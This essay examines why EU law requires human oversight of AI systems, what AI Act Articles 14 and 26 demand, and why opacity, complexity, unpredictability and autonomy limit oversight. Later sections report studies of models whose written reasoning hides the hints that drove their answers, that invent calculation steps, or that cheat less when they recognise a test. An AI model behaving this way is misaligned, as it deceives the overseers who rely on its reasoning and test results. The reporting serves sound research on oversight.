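# Why AI systems need human oversight, and whether it protects human autonomy

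## The argument for human oversight and the rules built on it

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning a person to monitor the system in use and intervene to reduce harm. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and manufacturing have studied this kind of supervision for decades, because operators in those fields watch machines that mostly run themselves. European lawmakers have made it a legal duty for AI. They argue, with little change since 2019, that many AI systems are opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous, and that a human supervisor keeps such systems from undermining human autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life by their own reasons and choices. An essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) describes human involvement as the main safeguard against the risks of automation in three EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services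 Act and the AI Act.

Suppose a man who has lost his job applies to his city for help with the rent. An AI system compares his file with past cases, adds entries from the tax and population registers, gives him a low score and sends out a rejection. The official at the counter cannot tell him which entries produced the score because the system is opaque, meaning that people have limited ability to understand how it reaches its outputs. The system is also complex, because it links several databases and programs. It is unpredictable, because the supplier updated the software last month and nobody in the office knows whether it now treats people like him differently. It is partly autonomous, because it produces decisions with limited human intervention, and it sent the letter before anyone had read the file. The man does not know what to contest, and he may have to move in the meantime.

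Spelled out as premises, the case for putting an official in charge of that system runs as follows.

1. Many AI systems are opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous.
2. Systems with these properties sometimes produce wrong or unlawful outputs that their makers did not foresee, and that the people affected and the authorities can hardly detect or prove.
3. Such outputs do harm, and one of the harms is to human autonomy.
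4. Testing, documentation and other technical safeguards do not remove all of these outputs.
5. A person who monitors the system in use, and who has the power to override it, will notice enough of the remaining bad outputs, and correct them soon enough, to make harm less likely or less severe.
6. So where much is at stake, such a system should run only under human oversight.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the fifth premise, which is a claim about what people can do. It is hard to reconcile with the first, because an official who cannot see how a score arose has little to check it against. Someone could accept the first four premises and still conclude, for instance, that a city should not use such a system on benefit claims, or should use a simpler one. The third premise is also unclear about whose autonomy is at risk, which could be that of the man with the rent to pay or that of the official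 who supervises the system.

### How the wording took shape

The argument in this form is a reconstruction from several documents. The oldest is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission had appointed the year before. The guidelines list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Under that heading, they state that oversight helps ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or have other adverse effects, a statement that later documents carried forward.

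The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020 to prepare legislation, repeats the sentence on autonomy almost unchanged. By then more than 350 organisations had tested the experts' checklist, and the trial had shown that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. The White Paper also lists the four properties, but nine pages before the sentence on autonomy, in a passage about enforcing the law. There the Commission argues that opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour make it hard to check whether a system complies with EU rules on fundamental rights, and hard to enforce those rules. An authority, or a person in the position of the rejected claimant, may be unable to find out how a decision was made, and therefore unable to show that it broke the law.

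This argument is about missing evidence, so the natural remedy is better evidence, which is mostly what the Commission proposed. It responded to complexity and opacity with a duty to keep records of the programming and the training data. A box summarising its product safety plans matches opacity with transparency requirements, and complex supply chains with a duty on companies to cooperate. The box includes human oversight only for autonomous behaviour. The later passage on oversight opens with the sentence about human autonomy and then describes the forms oversight could take, without connecting oversight to the four properties.

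Two remarks elsewhere in the White Paper help to close the gap. The Commission observed that systems that keep learning in use may cause harm through correlations nobody could have anticipated at the design stage. If so, checks before release are not enough, and someone has to watch the system while it runs. The Commission also noted that officials have biases too, but the same bias in an AI system can affect far more people, without the social controls that restrain human behaviour. A flawed scoring rule, for example, applies to every claim in a city rather than to one official's caseload.

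The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which accompanied the White Paper, comes closest to supplying the missing step from the properties of AI systems to the need for human oversight. The Commission reasoned that a system that learns by itself may take decisions that depart from what its producers intended and its users expect. This raises the question of human control, which product safety law did not explicitly address for self-learning products, so the law might require human oversight as a safeguard over the whole life of the product. The argument rests on two of the four properties, unpredictability and partial autonomy. Opacity leads mainly to transparency duties, with oversight added "when relevant". For complexity, the Commission thought that the manufacturer's ordinary risk assessment already covered part of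 the problem.

Even this version does not argue for the fifth premise. The Commission gave reasons to want a person in control but assumed that the person would be able to exercise that control. It came close to the problem when it wrote that people need not follow every step of an algorithm but must be able to understand how it reached its decisions. Read strictly, this makes transparency a condition of oversight, so how useful a supervisor is depends on how far someone else has already made the system understandable.

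In October 2020 the German presidency of the Council of the European Union linked the properties of AI systems more closely to human oversight in *The Charter of Fundamental Rights in the context of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Its conclusions list opacity, complexity, bias, "a certain degree of unpredictability" and partly autonomous behaviour as challenges to meet if automated systems are to be compatible with fundamental rights. A later paragraph notes that complex and opaque applications take specialised expertise to understand and control, and calls human oversight and transparency essential to keeping AI systems within the law. It gives legal compliance, not human autonomy, as the aim. The Council could not adopt the text by consensus because one member state objected to the term "gender equality", so it has only the lesser standing of presidency conclusions, which 26 delegations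 supported or did not oppose.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft AI Act, presents the draft as the result of this line of work, from the expert group through the White Paper and the more than 1,250 comments on it. By then the list of properties had become a table of five characteristics, with dependence on data added to the four already named. Dependence on data matters for the rejected claimant because, if past officials wrongly turned down people like him, a system trained on their decisions will do the same, and each rejection will look normal to a supervisor who knows the office's record.

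The list has kept changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as examples of risks inherent to AI. Opacity and unpredictability remain, but complexity and partial autonomy are not among the examples, even though partial autonomy was the property the Commission had tied most directly to the need for a supervisor.

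### Forms of oversight

The European Commission's White Paper gave four examples of human oversight: a person approves each output before it takes effect, a person can review the output afterwards, a person monitors the system live and can switch it off, or the designers build limits into the system. The Commission said the form of oversight should depend on the system's intended use and its effects on the people concerned.

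Practitioners usually distinguish between a human in the loop, where no output takes effect until a person has acted on it, and a human on the loop, where the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Computer scientists use the first term loosely, both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to separate the two by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop and their role is constitutive. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop and their role is corrective, meaning that they can prevent, change or reverse it. The paper illustrates the difference with two neighbouring steps on an old scale of automation. At the lower step, the computer carries out its suggestion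 if the human approves, and at the higher one it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as a single step up in machine authority, but if the operator is distracted, the suggestion is not carried out at the lower step and goes ahead at the higher one.

Corrective involvement is synchronous if the person can step in before a particular output takes effect, and asynchronous if the person reviews logs or samples later and changes how the system will behave in future. In the remaining kind, anticipatory oversight, a person decides before the system acts what its goals and limits are and when it must request human input.

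| Form of oversight | Example from the European Commission | Place in the scheme of Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Only a person may reject an application for social security | In the loop: constitutive |
| Review afterwards | A system rejects a credit card application, and a person can review the rejection | On the loop, but between synchronous and asynchronous |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | A stop button or procedure in a driverless car | On the loop: synchronous |
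| Limits set in design | A driverless car stops operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable | On the loop: anticipatory, if someone can revise the limit |

Two rows fit the scheme badly. A review on request comes after the rejection has taken effect, so it is not synchronous, but it is hardly asynchronous either, because its purpose is to undo that rejection rather than improve later decisions. It may be the form of oversight that matters most to the person rejected. The scheme can accommodate it if the original decision and the review count as a single process, and Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of a process. They count limits set in design as human involvement only if somebody can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits while it is in service, so a rule fixed once in advance is only design. That seems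 right, since otherwise every engineering decision would be oversight and the word would mean very little.

A larger disagreement concerns the form that the Commission listed first. Baum and Laux hold that oversight is inherently corrective, so an official who must sign every rejection is part of the process and does not oversee it merely by signing, since she may sign without reading. To be an overseer, she must be systematically prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene where that substantially reduces the risk. The same official can hold both roles, and in a small benefits office she probably will, but then she is checking a process that she also operates, which creates conflicts of interest and exposes her to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output). Where nobody else is available, they recommend a second, independent overseer further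 up who looks at patterns across many cases. The distinction also affects how to read the law. The data-protection rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing" seems to require only that a human was present in the chain, which a signature can satisfy, whereas the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

The fullest working definition comes from a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less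 severe.

Because the definition requires oversight to be deliberate, it excludes a colleague who happens to notice an odd letter. An organisation has to give someone the task and train them for it. The definition also allows several people to share the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In the benefits office, these could fall to a caseworker, an analyst who tracks rejection rates by neighbourhood, and a compliance officer who can order the supplier to retrain the system. Only the analyst would have much chance of noticing that the training data were skewed.

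The definition measures oversight by the harm it prevents, so a supervisor who is present and conscientious but prevents no harm does not count as effective. That is a stricter test than most organisations apply to themselves. The definition does not mention human autonomy, and covers it only if its loss counts as a harm. At the same seminar, recorded in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg named human agency and autonomy as one of several objectives that oversight can serve, along with risk mitigation, trustworthiness and accountability. She pointed out that the AI Act is much narrower.

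### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest duties, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in an annex to the Act, or if it is a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The annex lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the system that turned down the rent application would normally be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In this case, the software supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer.

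Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, and they must be in proportion to the risks, to the system's level of autonomy and to the context. They must put the overseer in a position, as far as is appropriate, to do five things:

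- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, while the rest of the article is purely corrective.

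Article 26 requires the deployer, here the city, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These people may be employees who work with the system or outsiders. As Lauber-Rönsberg notes in the report by Langer and colleagues, private end users have no such duty, and the requirements do not apply to a system that only performs a preparatory task. She asks how to interpret the exception for preparatory tasks, which matters in practice because a supplier could describe a score as mere preparation for an official's decision. The Act limits this loophole by classifying any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

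Together, the two articles describe a capable overseer with real power, which the White Paper did not. They set no success rate for the overseer and no threshold for what counts as effective. They leave most of the practical detail to the provider, who decides which measures are appropriate, and to technical standards that were still overdue in 2026. Neither article entitles the rejected claimant to have the overseer look at his case. He has to rely on other law for that, mainly data-protection law.

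In Article 14, a rule about risk, the word "autonomy" refers to the machine. Human autonomy, the benefit that the expert group named first, appears instead in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text of an EU law. Under Recital 27, which refers back to the 2019 guidelines, human agency and oversight means that AI systems serve people as tools, respect human dignity and personal autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

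The legislators combined the oversight requirement in Article 14 with requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency and accuracy. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a way to deal with the residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. The legal scholar Melanie Fink, whose commentary on the article Leiden University (2026) presented in May, warns against treating a human in the loop as an excuse to relax the other safeguards. A city may be tempted to do so because an official's signature costs less than an audit of its data.

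### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. But the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were behind schedule, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed both dates. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

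If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the city bought its scoring software in 2025 and never significantly changes the design, the claimant could wait until August 2030 for the supervisor the Act requires.

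The amending regulation also changes the content of the duties in two places. First, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product safety rules that protect people at least as well can apply in place of the requirements for AI in products, including Article 14. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way. Second, the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI is now a duty to take measures that support their understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so this second change matters most for the many systems that are not high-risk, where the general duty was the main rule on what staff must know.

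Other laws treat autonomy and oversight differently from the AI Act. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, includes individual autonomy in its operative text. Article 7 obliges states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever AI is used, and Article 8 calls for oversight suited to the context and the risks. The Convention protects autonomy more strongly than the AI Act, but its rules on who must supervise AI are much weaker because each state decides who oversees what. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision. This category includes AI used to decide eligibility for public services. The Korean law took effect almost two years before the AI Act's oversight requirements are first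 due to apply.

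## What testing and explanation leave unknown about AI systems

The case for oversight rests partly on the factual claims that many AI systems are opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous, and that technical safeguards do not remove all of their bad outputs. Engineers can test a system and try to explain how it works before it goes into use, but how much they still don't know depends on which of these four properties it has, and how strongly. A supervisor can learn some of what they missed, because she sees the system handle real cases and often knows things about those cases that never entered the database. However, the same properties that make her supervision necessary also make it more difficult.

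### Opacity and explanations made afterwards

An official may be unable to explain a claimant's low score for different reasons. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical expertise, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms at the scale at which they become useful. The city can address secrecy in its contract with the supplier, and it can hire or train experts, but the third source is harder to deal with. A learned model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training until the model's outputs fit the examples, and usually no single number represents anything an official would recognise as a reason. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies Claude learns in training "arrive inscrutable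 to us, the model's developers".

The usual remedy is to construct an explanation afterwards. Engineers fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first and use it to explain the first model's decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases, because nobody would need the original model if the explanation always matched it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one claimant in ten, and the official handling a claim does not know whether it is one of those cases.

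*How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions perfectly while relying on entirely different features, because features in real data tend to go together. Suppose the benefits score depends on late rent payments, and late payments in that city are concentrated in one district. An explanation that mentions only the district could then match every score. The official would tell the claimant in good faith that his address had counted against him, and the claimant would contest the use of his address instead of the record of late payments.

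Rudin gives an example from the American courts, where judges use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS could still be biased, since a tool can treat groups unequally through correlated features alone. But outsiders were arguing about what the model contained on the basis of an approximation, because secrecy and scale kept them from examining the model itself.

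Many explanations of image systems are heat maps that mark the parts of a picture on which the output depended. In an example that Rudin reproduces, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. A radiologist with such a map would know which parts of a scan affected the output, but not how the system interpreted them.

A person can add knowledge from outside the data. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to weigh that herself. Similarly, a caseworker might know that a claimant missed an appointment because he was in hospital. Opacity makes such additions unreliable. If the caseworker doesn't know what is already in the score, she may correct an omission or count the same fact twice, and she can't tell which. Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the current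 crime.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

Language models seem to offer a way round this, because many of them write out a series of reasoning steps in ordinary language before they answer. A caseworker could read this chain of thought as she would read a colleague's note on the file. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps. If some of that information bypasses the steps, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps show at most part of how the model reached its answer. One way to check is to alter the steps. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not using them.

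Another way is to plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Another model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models and had little to do with their size.

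The result depends heavily on the judging method. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave an average of 82.6%, and the two methods' results differed most for hints that resemble social pressure.

| Hint placed in the question | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
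|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag contains the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search and the judge gave different results for the professor's opinion, probably because the search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. A human reader may likewise see that the reasoning mentions a senior colleague's view without learning that this view decided the case. Such hints are also the most likely to occur in an office, where a file may contain an earlier rejection or a manager's remark.

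An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found that models acknowledged the hints much less often, 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A supervisor therefore couldn't rely on any single percentage to decide how far to trust the reasoning text. A supervisor who read only the final answers would also miss most of the acknowledgments. A rough keyword count found acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

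Even an honest chain of thought may not show the reader which step decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each reasoning step contributed to the result. They restarted the model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the share of restarts that reached that answer after the step minus the share before it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first had no effect, but the second, which led the model to a wrong sign in the position of one point, raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

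Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. This difference is mildly encouraging for oversight, which is mainly concerned with wrong answers. However, the experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they provide little evidence about how a caseworker would do with a benefits file.

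Researchers can also trace a model's computation directly instead of relying on the text it writes. When Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59, it found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce the intermediate steps.

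This kind of tracing comes closest to showing a supervisor the real reasons, but it is far too slow for her to use. In March 2025 it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. She therefore has to rely on the text. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help a monitor even when it is not strictly faithful, and Du and colleagues cite findings that reasoning tends to be faithful where the model needs it to solve the problem. She therefore has good reason to intervene when a passage looks suspicious, but a clean passage is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which investigated a security incident, found that models may also give invalid justifications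 for what they do, which could mislead a reader who took them at face value.

### Complexity and accidents without a broken part

A system can be hard to understand even if each of its parts is simple, because the parts can affect each other. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so 5 parts make 10 pairs and 20 parts make 190. Twenty parts also make 1,140 groups of three, and if each part can be in just two states, the whole system can be in more than a million. Testers can examine 20 parts and perhaps 190 pairs, but not a million states. These counts are upper limits, since most pairs of parts in a well-designed system do not interact, and engineers divide systems into modules largely to prevent such interactions.

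Long lists of inputs also make data-entry errors more likely. A COMPAS score depends on more than 130 factors, which people enter from a questionnaire, so a typing error could give two defendants with identical histories different scores. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

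The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how complexity leads to accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly from one part to the next, leaving little chance to stop it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies the theory to AI. Most importantly for oversight, it points out that operators cannot comprehend the events in a normal accident as they happen, unlike those in an ordinary component failure.

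The benefits system could produce a small accident of this sort. Suppose the population register introduces a new code for people who share an address. The scoring program does not recognise the code and treats the field as empty. Because past applicants who left that field empty were often hiding a lodger, the program lowers the score, and the letter program sends out the rejections overnight. All three components have worked as specified. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of predictive accuracy, draws on the engineering discipline of systems safety to argue that accidents can occur when no component has failed. It also argues that work on AI routinely blurs the difference between reliable components and a safe system. A supplier's proof that the scoring program is accurate therefore does not show that the whole benefits system is safe.

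*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Maas that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents. He attributes this to complexity, opacity, the speed at which systems interact, designers' competing objectives and the race between companies. The remedies include making systems more interpretable, integrating them less into important social functions, and limiting their autonomy or speed. These all change the system instead of adding a person to watch it, which makes sense if the problem is that the person watching cannot follow events.

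Perrow's theory has limits, some of which he set himself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he did not count the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger or the Chernobyl explosion as normal accidents, because he thought they involved serious managerial failures and were not inevitable. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others later studied organisations that run dangerous technology and avoid accidents. These high-reliability organisations let every team member make decisions within their expertise. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concludes that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation.

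The disagreement is about whether people can notice small anomalies and act on them before they combine. In the register example they might, because a caseworker who sees six rejections from the same block of flats in one morning has evidence that no test of a single component would have produced, and she may know that the flats are student housing. To act on that evidence, she has to suspect the system rather than the students, find out which of several offices and suppliers is responsible, and have permission to stop the letters in the meantime.

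That last condition raises a dilemma that *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* takes from Perrow. Central control makes a system less complex but more tightly coupled, and local control does the opposite. If every caseworker can halt the system, there will be many uncoordinated interventions. If only headquarters can halt it, the letters will probably go out before it does. Perrow also observed that safety devices sometimes cause accidents by adding complexity. A supervisor with her own screen, alerts and override procedure is one more part of the system, and her corrections become data that other parts may use.

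### Unpredictability and what a clean test record proves

Testing can show that failures are rare, but it can almost never show that there are none. Suppose the supplier tests the benefits system on 3,000 claims, drawn at random from the kind the city receives, and it handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance is even lower for higher rates, so the supplier can rule them out with 95% confidence. But the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures over a million uses.

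The true rate may be much lower than this ceiling, or even zero. As a rule of thumb, the ceiling after n clean tests is 3/n. The supplier would need about three million clean tests to lower it to one failure in a million, and a single failure among the original 3,000 would raise it to roughly 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a failure. At that rate, a million decisions would include a thousand errors. These would be a nuisance if the system files emails, but if it wrongly refused rent support, a thousand households could be at risk of losing their homes.

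The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for small groups. If 60 of the 3,000 test claims came from people with a particular disability, the system could get all 60 right and still be wrong about almost 5% of claimants with that disability.

All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in use, but circumstances may change after testing. Rents rise or a factory closes, and the system receives applications unlike any in its training data. Gaube and colleagues list the gradual decline in performance that can follow, known as model drift, among the sources of harm that oversight has to deal with. The model may also change when the supplier installs an update, and strictly speaking the 3,000 tests then describe a different system from the one in use. A system that keeps learning in use is always moving away from the tested version.

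For language models, test cases are often unlike real use from the start. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, names three causes: tests cover too few situations, the situations are unrepresentative, and models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. It proposes running the new model on real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. That should help with all three, but past conversations cannot include uses that people find only after the new model is released.

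Models' recognition of tests has become a practical problem because it does not always distort the results in the same direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests gave the models long tasks in which they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a model that behaved well only when tested would do better in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but the purpose they attributed to the test did. Stating the correct objective shifted performance substantially in one direction, and stating an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the other.

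An informal experiment found a more worrying pattern in another company's model, which cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one line of text in one artificial setting, but it shows that the problem can appear from one version of a product to the next.

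Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards, gave similar results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers who could inspect the model's internal states judged that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The share for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic published how often this happened but almost nothing about how it changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the audit results are too favourable or too harsh, or by how much.

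People who monitor a system in use avoid part of this problem because they see a sample of real cases, including ones nobody thought to test. This is the best technical argument for oversight during use, and developers act on it. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. But monitoring does not get easier as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

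Unpredictability also affects the supervisor's judgment. She learns from experience where the system tends to go wrong, but an update can make that experience misleading overnight without any sign on her screen. If the system fails on one file in a thousand, a caseworker who reads 40 files a day will see a failure about every five weeks, which is not often enough to learn what one looks like. If she has reviewed 3,000 files and found nothing wrong, she can put the same 0.1% ceiling on the failure rate as the supplier did, but only if she would have recognised a failure.

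### Partial autonomy, speed and longer tasks

Every AI system has some autonomy, but most are not fully autonomous. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of an AI system, which the European Commission quoted in its impact assessment, refers to "varying levels of autonomy". For a supervisor, the level depends on how much the system may do before it needs approval, how fast it acts, and whether anyone can undo the result. A program that drafts 2,000 rejection letters and leaves them in a queue has little autonomy in this sense. If a small change of settings lets it send the letters too, it can affect 2,000 people before anyone has reviewed what it wrote.

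Speed alone can prevent a person from reviewing most of a system's decisions. If the system sends 2,000 letters an hour and a caseworker needs ten minutes for each file, she can check six, or 0.3%. If an update at nine in the morning introduces an error and she notices it at noon, 6,000 letters have gone out. It is worth stopping the rest and writing to those affected, but an apology will not get a claimant his flat back if he has already given notice.

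AI agents plan and carry out many steps without approval for each one, which extends the problem from single outputs to whole tasks. Researchers measure this independence by the length of the tasks a system can finish alone. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the system on the same set, and find the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. By late 2026, the strongest models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 advanced systems, calls the pace of development extraordinary.

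The measure is based on how long a task takes a person. The machine may take far less time, so the supervisor can face several days' worth of work in an afternoon. A success rate of one half is also far below what anyone would accept in a benefits office, and somebody has to find out which tasks failed. Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Agents correct some of their own mistakes, which is one reason they can manage long tasks. When they don't, a person who sees only the finished product has to work out that something went wrong at, say, step 40.

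The least demanding thing a person can contribute is what Gaube and colleagues call handover, which means taking control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Partial autonomy makes this necessary, because a fully manual process has nothing to hand over. But the person has to know enough about the situation to take over safely, and the more the system has done without her, the less she is likely to know. Gaube and colleagues hold that to intervene, a person must both understand when action is needed and have the control to carry it out, so a stop button without that understanding is not enough.

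### Simple models and narrow systems

Much of this applies only weakly to the many systems that use meaningful, well-organised data, such as income, age or number of convictions. Rudin finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on such data, and she disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity. COMPAS uses about 130 factors, but it predicts new arrests no more accurately than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because her team could read the simple models, they found errors in the data and in their own assumptions. Correcting these errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

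A model of that kind hardly has the four properties. An official can read all three rules and see which facts they ignore, and the model has few parts that could interact. If it accepts ages from 18 to 90 and up to 20 past crimes, there are only 1,533 possible inputs, so a tester can try every one and know exactly what the model will output for anybody. The ceiling of 3/n does not apply once every input has been tested. No amount of testing the software can settle whether the prediction is right about a given person. The system's autonomy depends on how the office uses it, and the office can insist that the score is not treated as a decision.

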